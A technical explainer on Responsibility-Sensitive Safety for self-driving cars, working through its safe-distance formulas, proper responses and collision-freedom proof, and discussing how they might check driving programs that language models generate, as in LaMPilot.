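# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a formal basis for driving policies written by language models

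## Driving policies, generated code and the case for a formal rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how much distance a self-driving car must keep from other road users and how it must react once it has lost that distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the rules at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Some research systems let a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write a short driving program whenever a passenger asks for something. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents one such system and cites RSS as the inspiration for its safety checks, a use that the inventors of RSS did not discuss.

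Engineers usually divide a self-driving car's work into three stages. Sensing uses cameras and other sensors to identify what is around the car. Planning determines what the car should do. Acting converts that decision into steering, braking and acceleration. The planning stage is also called the driving policy, and it covers both large decisions, such as changing lanes, and small ones, such as overtaking a particular car.

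Planning is the hard stage to test. A team can test a sensing system offline by running it on recordings in which people have marked every car and pedestrian. Recordings are of little use for testing a driving policy, because the other drivers would have reacted differently if the car had driven differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that human learners take their driving test on real roads for the same reason.

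"Safe" can mean two things here. Functional safety means that the hardware and software run without faults, such as a failed chip or a bug that disables the brakes. The car industry has a detailed standard for this, ISO 26262. Nominal safety means that a system running as designed also makes sound decisions. A car with no faults can still pull out in front of a lorry if its driving policy is poor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew of no standard for nominal safety when they wrote, so they proposed RSS as one.

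### From an instruction to a program

A conventional self-driving car will probably fail to carry out a passenger's instruction to "overtake the car ahead." Some cars use a chain of separate modules, and others use a single neural network that runs from sensors to controls. Ma and colleagues observe that both designs handle arbitrary requests poorly, and they propose a remedy from robotics.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed that a language model trained on code can write working robot controllers from plain instructions. They call such a controller a language model program, a term that covers any program a language model generates and a machine then executes. The prompt lists the functions the robot already has and gives a few examples of instructions paired with code. For the instruction "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model writes a two-line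 loop that keeps the robot moving sideways while the object detector reports no apple. People wrote the detector and the motor control beforehand. Ready-made functions like these, which a generated program may call but not change, are called functional primitives.

In LaMPilot, a program written by a language model serves as a temporary driving policy. In one worked example, the ego vehicle (the car that the policy controls) is on a highway, 44.9 metres behind another car, and both are travelling at 31.1 metres per second, or about 112 km/h. The passenger wants to overtake using the right lane. The generated program first looks up the ego vehicle's lane, the lane to its right and the vehicle in front. If there is no right lane or no vehicle to overtake, it tells the passenger and ends. Otherwise it enters a loop and calls a function named `is_safe_enter` on the right lane. While the function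 returns false, an ordinary autopilot keeps driving and the program tries again a moment later. When it returns true, the program sets the right lane as the target. A second loop then sets the target speed to one and a half times the other car's speed until the ego vehicle has passed it.

The whole thing fits on half a page and contains no steering angles or braking forces. Driving instructors talk in much the same way, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2017. They tell a pupil to follow one car or overtake another, never to "drive 13.7 meters at the current speed".

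The program's figure of one and a half times 31.1 metres per second comes to 46.7 metres per second, or 168 km/h. The generated text doesn't rule out that speed or define when a lane is safe to enter. If limits exist, they are in the functions that people wrote.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether models could drive a car directly instead of writing a program to do it. Four general-purpose models each had three simple tools, to look, move and stop, and drove a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones at no more than 3.5 metres per second. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. Delay was part of the problem, since the car keeps rolling while the model works out its next command. In one development run, with an earlier set of tools, the car covered 2.4 metres in that time. At the speed of the overtaking example, it would travel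 31 metres for every second of delay. A program largely avoids this problem because the model writes it beforehand, and the finished loop runs at the speed of ordinary software.

Models trained specially to drive from images and instructions have a different weakness in that they can drive competently without reliably doing what the passenger asked. The benchmark *Language2Drive* (2026) shows this by holding the traffic scene fixed and changing only the instruction. When a model writes a program instead, someone can at least read the code to see how the model interpreted the request.

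The reliability of a program written by a language model depends partly on the functions it can call. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on seven robot-arm tasks and varied how much the ready-made functions did. Success rates rose with high-level functions designed by people and fell as these were removed. With only low-level functions, no model matched in a single attempt the success rate of programs by human experts, who averaged 88.5 per cent but could debug as they went. Stronger models have come out since, and even in this study much of the gap closed when the models could see what had gone wrong and try again. Retrying is less useful in driving, because a car halfway through a bad lane change may not get a second attempt, whereas a robot arm that drops a cube can usually pick it up again. Designers therefore have good reason to give a driving program high-level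 functions, and the more those functions do, the more the car's safety depends on code that the language model did not write.

### What mileage can and cannot prove

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that driving a long way and counting accidents proves little about a driving policy's safety when accidents are rare. Their Lemma 1 concerns an event that has probability p, smaller than 0.1, in each independent trial. Over 1/p trials, the event is expected to happen about once, but the chance that it never happens is (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p. Because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for such small p, that chance is at least e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent.

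The bound is cautious, since for very small p the true probability is close to e⁻¹, about 37 per cent. So a car that kills someone once in a million hours, on average, has a better than one in three chance of completing a million hours of testing without killing anyone. In that case, the test results would be the same as those of a car that never kills anyone.

The paper takes the rate of fatal accidents under human drivers as 10⁻⁶ per hour. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles, and a car would have to drive more than that to support a claim that it is as good as a human. In the paper's view, society probably won't accept machines that are merely as good, so it proposes a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure is inspired by air bags and by aviation, where the paper gives it as the probability that a wing comes off in mid-air. A billion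 hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, but by the logic of the lemma even this is too little. Reducing the chance of a lucky clean record to 5 per cent takes about three times as many trials, or roughly 90 billion miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) had already made a similar argument in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They estimated that testing would require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

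Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is nine times the 30 million and less than one per cent of the 30 billion. Mileage on this scale is plenty for measuring common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a gap too large to be due to luck. The force of the mileage argument therefore depends on the target. There is already real evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but very little that they meet a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, and more driving will not supply it soon.

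The last step of the argument does not depend on the mileage target. If a fleet completes its 30 billion miles and an engineer then changes one line of the planning software, the old miles cannot show whether the change introduced a new failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the testing must start over. Taken literally, this is too strong, because correcting the spelling of an error message would not invalidate the old miles. But to justify keeping those miles, engineers must reason about what the changed line can and cannot affect, and mileage testing was supposed to make such reasoning about the code unnecessary.

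Simulated driving costs little, but according to the paper, a simulator must be validated separately for each driving policy. Suppose a team has shown that its simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. The team then switches to a policy that, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may well not model this confusion, because the old policy never provoked it, and testing the simulator with the old policy would not have revealed the omission.

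### Code that is new every time

All of this gets worse when a language model writes the policy. In ordinary development, a few lines change between releases, but in a system like LaMPilot the model writes a new top layer of the driving policy for every instruction, and that program may run only once, for less than a minute. Giving a one-minute overtaking program the billion hours of testing would mean running it sixty billion times before the passenger could use it.

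Testers could instead evaluate the generator. They would treat the language model, the prompt and the functions as one fixed system, have it write thousands of programs for thousands of instructions, and count the accidents across all of them. The pooled accident rate is worth measuring, but estimating it would still take a billion hours of driving, and each new version of the language model would restart the count. An average over many programs is also rather weak evidence that any particular program is safe.

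The shortage of evidence goes well beyond cars. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the programs that AI systems now write for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. Unlike most ordinary software, these programs come without tests that a programmer can rerun after every edit. The trials that stand in for tests take time and money and can give wrong results. Li and colleagues conclude that trustworthy evidence about such programs remains slow and expensive to gather, even as writing them becomes easy.

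Inspecting a program before it runs offers limited protection. Liang and colleagues reject any program that imports other code, uses Python's special internal variables or calls the functions that execute arbitrary text. These checks protect the computer but do not stop the robot from knocking something over. Liang and colleagues also admit that they cannot know in advance whether a response will be correct.

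A rule that makes no reference to the program is attractive because, if a fixed piece of software keeps the car within the rule whatever commands it receives, engineers have to establish the soundness of that software only once, and a new or mistaken program cannot undo their work. RSS suits this role because its definition does not depend on how the driving policy is built. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction by a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes RSS mainly as a way to break safety down into conditions that a machine can check at any moment, rather than as a method of driving. Engineers can put such checks around a controller whose inner workings nobody understands, but trust in the system then depends entirely on the checks and the assumptions behind them.

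### A mathematical reading of the duty of care

In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that a car never cause an accident and that it be careful enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. This is a weaker goal than avoiding every collision, which no car can guarantee while driving. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, could not escape if they all closed in, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked.

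RSS bases its definition of "careful" on the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires anyone whose actions could harm others to take reasonable care. Drivers could never set off if they had to prepare for the very worst that everyone around them might do, so they make reasonable assumptions about how bad things could get. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Under the RSS proposal, regulators would set the values.

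Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a reading of the law with three aims. First, it should be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand careful driving and that there would provably be no accidents if everyone followed it, a state called utopia. Second, it should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and does not hold up traffic. A rule that allowed a lane change only when nobody else had to adjust their speed would be very careful, but in most countries it would leave the car stuck in its lane. Third, it should be efficiently verifiable, meaning that someone can prove that a given car obeys it. This is hard because an innocent-looking move now could lead much later to an accident that is the car's fault. The rules are therefore designed so that a proof can go step by step, from one safe moment to the next.

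Soundness and usefulness conflict. If the policy assumed that the car in front could stop instantly at any moment, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and normal traffic would be impossible.

The formal definitions grow out of five common-sense rules, which Mobileye explains on its website much as an instructor might:

1. Do not hit the car in front. Leave enough room to stop if it brakes suddenly.
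2. Do not cut in recklessly. Leave enough room at the side as well, and respond when another driver drifts too close.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give. A car with priority must still give way if another driver ignores the signs and a crash would follow.
4. Take care where you cannot see far. Outside a school, expect a child who has not noticed you.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do it, even if that means crossing a lane line.

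China's ITS Industry Alliance has approved an RSS-based standard for how self-driving cars make decisions.

In this form the rules are not yet stated mathematically, so nobody can prove anything about them. Hasuo calls them principles of responsibility. He reserves the term "safety rule" for an exact condition paired with an exact response, which someone has to work out and prove separately for each of the many kinds of traffic situation. Even the first principle takes some work to make exact. Human drivers use the two-second rule, under which they pass a lamp post at least two seconds after the car in front. An exact version also has to account for how fast the car in front is going and how hard each car can brake.

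## How the safe distance is calculated

Time to collision (TTC), a simple way to judge a gap, is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present velocity. Emergency braking systems in 2018 used it to decide when to brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) show in *Vision Zero* why it is not enough. If a car drives at 10 metres per second behind another driving at 9.99, the gap closes at only one centimetre per second, so a system that brakes at a TTC of two seconds will do nothing until the gap is two centimetres. That is too late to avoid a collision if the front car brakes.

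RSS instead defines the safe distance as the smallest gap at which the rear car could still avoid a collision if the front car braked, under stated worst-case assumptions about both cars. For the two cars above, this distance is about 14 metres with the acceleration, braking and response values in the table below.

### Two cars in one lane

This calculation assumes that one car is behind another in a straight lane and that neither is reversing. The gap is measured from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. The formula uses both cars' speeds and four parameters. The values here are illustrative. A speed of 30 metres per second is 108 km/h.

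| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | response time: the delay before the rear car starts to react | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | hardest acceleration of the rear car during that delay | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | weakest braking the rear car will apply after the delay | 4 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | hardest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

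The names of the two braking parameters are easy to confuse. In the calculation, the rear car brakes at least as hard as the "minimum," and the front car brakes no harder than the "maximum."

In the worst case, the front car brakes at the maximum assumed rate from the start. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time, then brakes at the minimum assumed rate until it stops. Milder behavior leaves more room, so a gap that is safe in this case is safe in the others too. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a guide that applies the rules to common types of crash, adds the practical advantage that the software does not have to predict what other drivers intend.

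During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + ρ a_max,accel. It then has to stop. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). Applying this to both cars gives their stopping distances, and the gap must make up the difference between the rear car's total travel and the front car's:

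d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake))

The "max" keeps the safe distance from going negative when the front car is much faster. If the rear car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the front car at 30, the rest of the expression comes to about −16 metres with the same parameters, so any gap is enough.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, so the proof has to show that cars that start and finish apart can't collide in between. Hasuo does this by tracking the difference in speed. If the rear car is faster throughout, the gap shrinks until that car stops. If it is slower throughout, the gap grows. If it starts slower and becomes faster, the gap grows and then shrinks. In all three cases, the gap is smallest at the start or the end. No other case is possible as long as the front car brakes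 harder than the rear car, because once their speeds are equal, the front car slows more quickly and stays slower until both have stopped.

Under these assumptions the formula has no slack. Take a centimetre off the gap, and the worst case ends in a collision.

### The example at 30 metres per second

With the values in the table, the rear car covers 15.25 metres before it starts to brake and is then travelling at 31 metres per second. It needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

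In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the ego vehicle, which here is the rear car.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Time headway |
|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Response time of 1.5 s | 127 m | 4.2 s |
| No acceleration during the response time | 71 m | 2.4 s |
| Both cars brake at 4 m/s² | 23 m | 0.8 s |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s |

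One extra second of response time adds 48 metres to the safe distance. The car covers 30 of those metres at its initial speed of 30 metres per second, and accelerating for the extra second adds 2 more. The other 16 are extra braking distance, because the car starts braking at 33 metres per second instead of 31.

Equal braking makes an even bigger difference. Roughly three quarters of the 79 metres is needed because the front car might brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car is only guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s², and a faster computer would not remove that part of the gap.

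The two-second rule for human drivers gives 60 metres at 30 metres per second, so the formula is stricter at this speed. It is less strict in town, where at 15 metres per second it gives about 26 metres and the two-second rule gives 30. The two distances are equal at roughly 20 metres per second, or 71 km/h, because a fixed headway grows in proportion to speed while stopping distances grow with its square. The two-second rule also does not depend on the front car's speed. If the front car in the example were travelling at 20 metres per second instead of 30, the formula would give 110 metres and the two-second rule would still give 60.

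The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, suggests starting values of 1 second for a self-driving car's response time and 3.5 m/s² for acceleration. It keeps the braking rates at 4 and 8 m/s², a rule of thumb from German driving schools. At 30 metres per second, these values give a safe distance of 116 metres. With the 2-second response time that Intel allows a human driver, the distance is 182 metres, or about six seconds of headway, which hardly any drivers leave on a busy motorway.

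The assumption about acceleration seems to add the most unnecessary distance, since few drivers speed up while closing on the car in front. In Intel's example, at 50 km/h with a response time of 2 seconds, the safe distance is 40 metres without acceleration and about 80 with acceleration of 4 m/s², whereas German drivers customarily leave 25. Intel's *Construction of the RSS Scenes between two vehicles* describes settings that reduce the distance by capping the assumed speed at the speed limit, or at 5 or 10 per cent above it, and acknowledges that this goes beyond the RSS paper. Intel decided against dropping the acceleration term whenever the ego vehicle has no planned acceleration, because a car can still gain speed on a downhill slope, and because the distance would apply regardless of the car's plan if the formula became a regulation.

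A crash may still be avoidable when the gap is below the safe distance. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating near-crashes to test self-driving software, attributes the formula's caution to the response time and weak braking it assumes for the rear car, which together can overstate the room a car needs to escape. The formula also leaves out steering. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) derives a following distance for cars that may swerve as well as brake. It permits closer following at high speeds, and at low speeds the cars can go back to the RSS distance.

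### Changing how the rear car brakes

In the basic formula, the rear car switches instantly from accelerating to braking at 4 m/s², which passengers would feel as a jolt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues generalised the definition in 2018 by replacing this sequence with a "braking profile", any rule that determines the car's future speed from its present speed and acceleration. A gap is safe for a given pair of profiles if the two cars stop without colliding when each follows its own profile.

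Their main example is gradual braking, for use in cars with human drivers. The deceleration builds up at a steady rate j_max until it reaches a_min,brake and then stays there. (Engineers call a change in acceleration over time "jerk".) For a car that starts at speed v with zero acceleration and is fast enough to reach full braking, the build-up takes T = a_min,brake / j_max seconds. The stopping distance is then

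v T − j_max T³ / 6 + (v − ½ j_max T²)² / (2 a_min,brake)

With an illustrative j_max of 2 m/s³, the build-up takes 2 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second covers 57.3 metres in that time and slows to 26 metres per second. It needs another 84.5 metres to stop. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance of 56.25 metres leaves a safe distance of about 86 metres. That is only 7 metres more than in the original example, but the comparison slightly understates the extra distance gradual braking needs, because this calculation includes no response time.

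The formula can also account for road surface and visibility. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to adapt the safe distance to these conditions. It limits the rear car's assumed braking to what the tyres can achieve on the reported surface. It also adds a margin that grows with speed and as visibility worsens, and is zero in perfect visibility.

### When the rear car has the better brakes

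The proof above works only if the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, but it is easy to miss because the formula produces a number even when the assumption is false. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found this gap in the proof's coverage while checking the equations for *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a joint project with Intel.

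Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 6 m/s², as might happen when a sports car follows a loaded van. The rear car travels 15.25 metres before braking and 60.06 metres while braking, for a total of 75.31 metres. The front car travels 75 metres, so the formula gives a safe distance of 31 centimetres.

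A gap of 31 centimetres is not safe, because the rear car gains a metre on the front car during the response time. The gap is gone after 0.28 seconds, before the rear car starts to brake. At the end of the response time, the rear car is doing 31 metres per second and the front car 27. The rear car then slows more quickly than the front car, by 2 m/s², but it takes 2 seconds to remove the difference of 4 metres per second and gains another 4 metres in that time. Both cars are then doing 15 metres per second. After that, the gap would widen again until the cars stopped, so comparing only their stopping positions does not reveal the collision. The cars need a gap of 1 + 4 = 5 metres.

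Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by calculating the gap at the moment of equal speed as well, and requiring the larger of the two results. The additional check matters when the rear car has the stronger brakes and is also the faster car at the end of the response time. If Δ stands for the difference in speed at that point, Δ = v_r − v_f + (a_max,accel + a_max,brake) ρ, the distance for the additional check is

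(v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a_max,accel + a_max,brake) ρ² + Δ² / (2 (a_min,brake − a_max,brake))

This applies if both cars are still moving when their speeds become equal. With the numbers above, Δ is 4 and the result is 5 metres.

How often this matters depends on what a_min,brake means, and writers on RSS disagree. Hasuo takes it to be the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Comfortable braking is nearly always weaker than another car's emergency braking, so the assumption holds almost by definition. Koopman and colleagues treat it as the least braking the rear car can deliver. In that case, a car with excellent brakes behind a vehicle with poor ones breaks the assumption, and an engineer who sets the parameters separately for each vehicle could break it without noticing. *SanDRA* (2025), a driving system that checks a language model's decisions against formal traffic rules, avoids this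 problem by requiring in its safe-distance rule that the leading vehicle be able to brake harder than the ego vehicle.

### Cars driving towards each other

The same-direction formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance because the front car keeps moving away while it brakes. An oncoming car keeps getting closer while it brakes, so for both cars to stop before they meet, the safe distance must be at least the sum of their stopping distances.

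Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give speeds a sign according to the permitted direction of the lane. Car 1 drives the right way, so v_1 is zero or positive. Car 2 drives the wrong way, perhaps while overtaking on a country road, so v_2 is negative. In the worst case, both accelerate towards each other for the response time and reach the speeds v_1,ρ = v_1 + ρ a_max,accel and v_2,ρ = |v_2| + ρ a_max,accel. The safe distance is

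d_min = ½ (v_1 + v_1,ρ) ρ + v_1,ρ² / (2 a_min,brake,correct) + ½ (|v_2| + v_2,ρ) ρ + v_2,ρ² / (2 a_min,brake)

Each term that begins with ½ is a car's average speed multiplied by time, which gives the distance the car covers before it reacts. The new parameter, a_min,brake,correct, is the minimum braking required of the car in its own lane. It is lower than the minimum for the car on the wrong side because, Mobileye argues, people would consider it fair for the driver who strays into the oncoming lane to brake harder. Intel suggests 3 m/s² for the car in its own lane and 4 m/s² for the other.

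If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with the response time and acceleration of the first example, each covers 15.25 metres before it brakes. The car in its own lane then needs 160.2 metres to stop, and the other car needs 120.1. The safe distance is the total, about 311 metres, which is nearly four times the safe following distance at the same speed.

### Distance to the side

Longitudinal distances run along the lane, and lateral distances run across it. The lateral formula has the same pattern as the oncoming one. Car 1 is on the left, car 2 is on the right, and lateral speeds are positive towards the right. For the response time, both cars accelerate sideways towards each other at a_lat,accel. They then brake sideways at a_lat,brake until neither is moving across the road. Writing v_1,ρ = v_1 + ρ a_lat,accel and v_2,ρ = v_2 − ρ a_lat,accel for the lateral speeds at the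 end of the response time, the safe distance between the right side of car 1 and the left side of car 2 is

d_min = μ + max(0, ½ (v_1 + v_1,ρ) ρ + v_1,ρ² / (2 a_lat,brake) − (½ (v_2 + v_2,ρ) ρ − v_2,ρ² / (2 a_lat,brake)))

If a car is still moving away from its neighbour when it begins to brake, the squared term adds its braking distance to the required gap when it should subtract it. The error is harmless because it makes the required gap larger. The definition covers every point on the vehicle, including an open door or a swinging trailer.

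The margin μ is the space that must remain after both cars have stopped moving sideways. Intel suggests 10 centimetres, along with 0.2 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for lateral braking. These values are small because cars have to be able to pass each other. Two cars 2 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3-metre lanes, are 1 metre apart, and each is half a metre from its lane border.

Suppose a self-driving car with a response time of 1 second drives straight ahead beside a human driver with a response time of 2 seconds. (The RSS paper uses the same response time, ρ, for both.) In the worst case, the human driver's car moves 0.4 metres sideways before the driver reacts and another 0.1 metres while braking, and the self-driving car moves 0.125 metres in all. Adding μ gives a safe distance of about 0.73 metres, so the pair can drive side by side. Two human drivers would need 1.1 metres,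 slightly more than the lanes allow. If the human driver beside the self-driving car is already drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second, the safe distance almost triples, to 2.1 metres.

### Why lateral speed needs a tolerance

A parked car's longitudinal speed stays at exactly zero, but a moving car's lateral speed never does for long, because every driver and steering system makes small corrections. No moving car could therefore obey a rule that required it to stop all sideways movement.

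Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define a μ-lateral velocity, which ignores small wobbles. For a point on the car at lateral position l at time t, let t_out be the next time the point is μ/2 to either side of l, and let l_out be its position then. The μ-lateral velocity is zero if the point returns to l before t_out or never gets μ/2 away. Otherwise, it is (l_out − l) / (t_out − t).

If μ is 10 centimetres, a car that sways 2 centimetres to each side of its line has a μ-lateral velocity of zero, however quickly it sways, because it never moves 5 centimetres from any earlier position. A car that moves 5 centimetres to the right in a quarter of a second, without returning to its starting position, has a μ-lateral velocity of 0.2 metres per second.

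The definition refers to where the car will be later, which is a problem for software that must decide now. Someone analysing a recording can apply it exactly, but a car on the road has to estimate future positions, using its own plan for itself and recent movement for other road users. Hasuo's requirement that a safety condition use only present values is therefore harder to meet across the lane than along it.

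### Making a curved road straight

The formulas assume straight lanes of constant width. To use them on real roads, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues convert each map position into a position relative to the lane.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety models the centre of the lane as a smooth curve made of straight pieces and circular arcs, and gives each point in the lane two coordinates. The longitudinal coordinate is the position along the curve directly level with the point. The lateral coordinate is the distance from the centre line divided by the width of the lane there, so it runs from −½ at one edge to ½ at the other. Each point has only one pair of coordinates if the lane is no wider than half the radius of any bend, which is true of practical roads. Lateral and longitudinal speeds are the rates at which the two coordinates change.

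A car that follows a bend perfectly is turning on the map but has no lateral speed in these coordinates. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane moves further from the centre line without making a sideways manoeuvre. Because lateral position is divided by the lane width, the car's lateral coordinate stays at ½ and its lateral speed is zero. A car that cuts across the lane at 10 metres per second, at an angle of 20 degrees, moves at 9.4 metres per second along the lane and 3.4 across it.

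Converting to lane coordinates can break the formulas' assumption of constant acceleration, because an acceleration that is constant on the road may vary in lane coordinates. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* gives examples. A sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² is 0.25 lane widths per second squared in a 4-metre lane and 0.5 in a 2-metre lane, so the converted value would change midway as a car moved from one lane to the other, even if its acceleration on the road stayed constant. Bends distort longitudinal values as well. In a 4-metre lane that follows a half-circle with an inner radius of 50 metres, the inner edge is 157.1 metres long and the outer edge 169.7. The same acceleration therefore converts to about 4 per cent more on the inside than on the centre line, and about 4 per cent less on the outside.

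Intel's library solves this by building a separate coordinate system, in metres, for each pair of vehicles. It joins all the lanes that matter to the pair into one area and records only the minimum and maximum length and width of each piece. It then places the vehicles as close together as those extremes allow, which has the same effect as making the vehicles bigger. This makes the formulas work again, with errors that are on the side of caution but can be large. In one of Intel's examples, two cars are 17 metres apart, but the library calculates 11 because the area includes a bend behind the rear car. Cutting the area off at the rear car corrects the result to 17.

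## What a car must do when the distance is unsafe, and what is proved

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe, because cars can touch only if they are close in both directions at once. Two cars driving side by side on a motorway have no longitudinal gap, but they are not in danger if the lateral gap is big enough. The same is true of two cars in the same lane, which have no lateral gap, if the longitudinal gap is big enough. If one unsafe distance were enough, a car's situation on a busy motorway would count as dangerous almost all the time.

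What each car must then do depends on when the danger began. The danger threshold time, t_b, is the earliest moment from which the situation has been dangerous without interruption. The longitudinal and lateral distances each have a threshold time of their own, and t_b is the later of the two:

t_b = max(t_b,long, t_b,lat)

The response time runs from t_b. If the cars regain a safe distance and then lose it again, t_b moves to the time of the new loss and the response time restarts. The restart is harmless because a safe distance always includes enough room for one full response time.

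### The proper response

The proper response is the set of limits on acceleration that RSS imposes on each car during a dangerous situation.

| Position when the danger began | Car | During the response time | After the response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behind the other | Rear car | Accelerate at no more than a_max,accel | Brake at a_min,brake or harder until the distance is safe |
| | Front car | Brake no harder than a_max,brake | Same limit, until the distance is safe |
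| Driving towards each other | Car in its own lane | Accelerate at no more than a_max,accel | Brake at a_min,brake,correct or harder until it stops |
| | Car on the wrong side | Accelerate at no more than a_max,accel | Brake at a_min,brake or harder until it stops |
| Side by side | Both cars | Accelerate sideways at no more than a_lat,accel | Brake sideways at a_lat,brake or harder until the drift ends, then make no move towards the other car |

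These limits are the worst-case assumptions of the safe-distance formulas, turned into duties.

When another car is too close behind, the front car's only duty is to brake no harder than a_max,brake. Taken literally, this means that if the regulator sets a_max,brake at 8 m/s², a car capable of braking at 10 m/s² must brake at no more than 8 m/s² while the other car is too close.

No real car can switch instantly from braking sideways to driving perfectly straight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore limit the total distance the car drifts sideways after its response time. The car may brake harder at first and ease off later, provided that it drifts no further than it would have under constant braking at a_lat,brake.

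A car that has stopped must not start again while the situation is dangerous. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the safe distance behind a stationary car is 37.5 centimetres, so the rule hardly matters. With Intel's suggested response time of 1 second and acceleration of 3.5 m/s², it is 3.3 metres. In a traffic jam, a car would have to wait for the one in front to move off if it had stopped any closer.

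### The gap lost last decides who must act

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 metres per second, and another car is 20 metres ahead in the next lane at the same speed. The safe following distance in the first worked example was 79 metres, so the longitudinal distance is unsafe, but the lateral distance is safe, so there is no danger. The other car then drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane until the lateral distance is unsafe too. Because the lateral distance became unsafe last, the lateral response applies. The other car has to stop drifting, and the ego vehicle must not move sideways towards it but does not have to brake yet.

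Suppose instead that the other car changes lanes 100 metres ahead. The lateral distance becomes unsafe, but the longitudinal distance is still safe, so the lane change puts nobody in danger. If the other car then slows down until the longitudinal distance is also unsafe, that distance was the last to become unsafe, so the ego vehicle must brake.

Both cases can end with a car too close in front of the ego vehicle in its own lane. The order of events determines which driver has to correct it, and RSS uses that order to give the rule against reckless cutting in an exact meaning. Software therefore cannot determine which response applies from the present positions and speeds alone. It also needs a record of when each distance became unsafe.

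### Why the responses prevent collisions

Lemma 5 in the RSS paper covers a road with several lanes that all follow the same course. If every car always complies with the proper response, there will be no collisions. The proof uses induction to show that, for any two cars, each safe moment leads to another safe moment with no crash in between.

1. Begin at a moment when the situation is not dangerous.
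2. If it never becomes dangerous, the cars never collide, because a collision requires both distances to be unsafe.
3. Otherwise, take the first moment at which it becomes dangerous. Both cars start their proper response. Until that moment at least one distance was safe, which means by definition that there is still room to complete the response without a collision.
4. The response continues until the situation is no longer dangerous, or the cars have stopped getting closer along the lane, or they have stopped getting closer across it.
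5. If the cars later return to a situation that is not dangerous, the argument starts again from step 1. If they never do, they also never collide.

The argument must start from a safe moment. In the paper, this is when one of the two cars first sets off, since a parked car must not set off in a dangerous situation. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) instead states a separate condition that no pair of cars is in a dangerous situation at time zero.

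The condition is easy to satisfy for a car that follows the rules from the moment it leaves its parking space, but harder for software that takes over at speed, as a language model program usually does. In the LaMPilot example, the ego vehicle was 44.9 metres behind another car and both were travelling at 31.1 metres per second. With the parameter values of the first worked example, the safe distance at that speed is 84 metres, so the program would start in a dangerous situation and the proof would not cover it. If both cars brake at 8 m/s² instead, the safe distance is about 20 metres and the proof applies.

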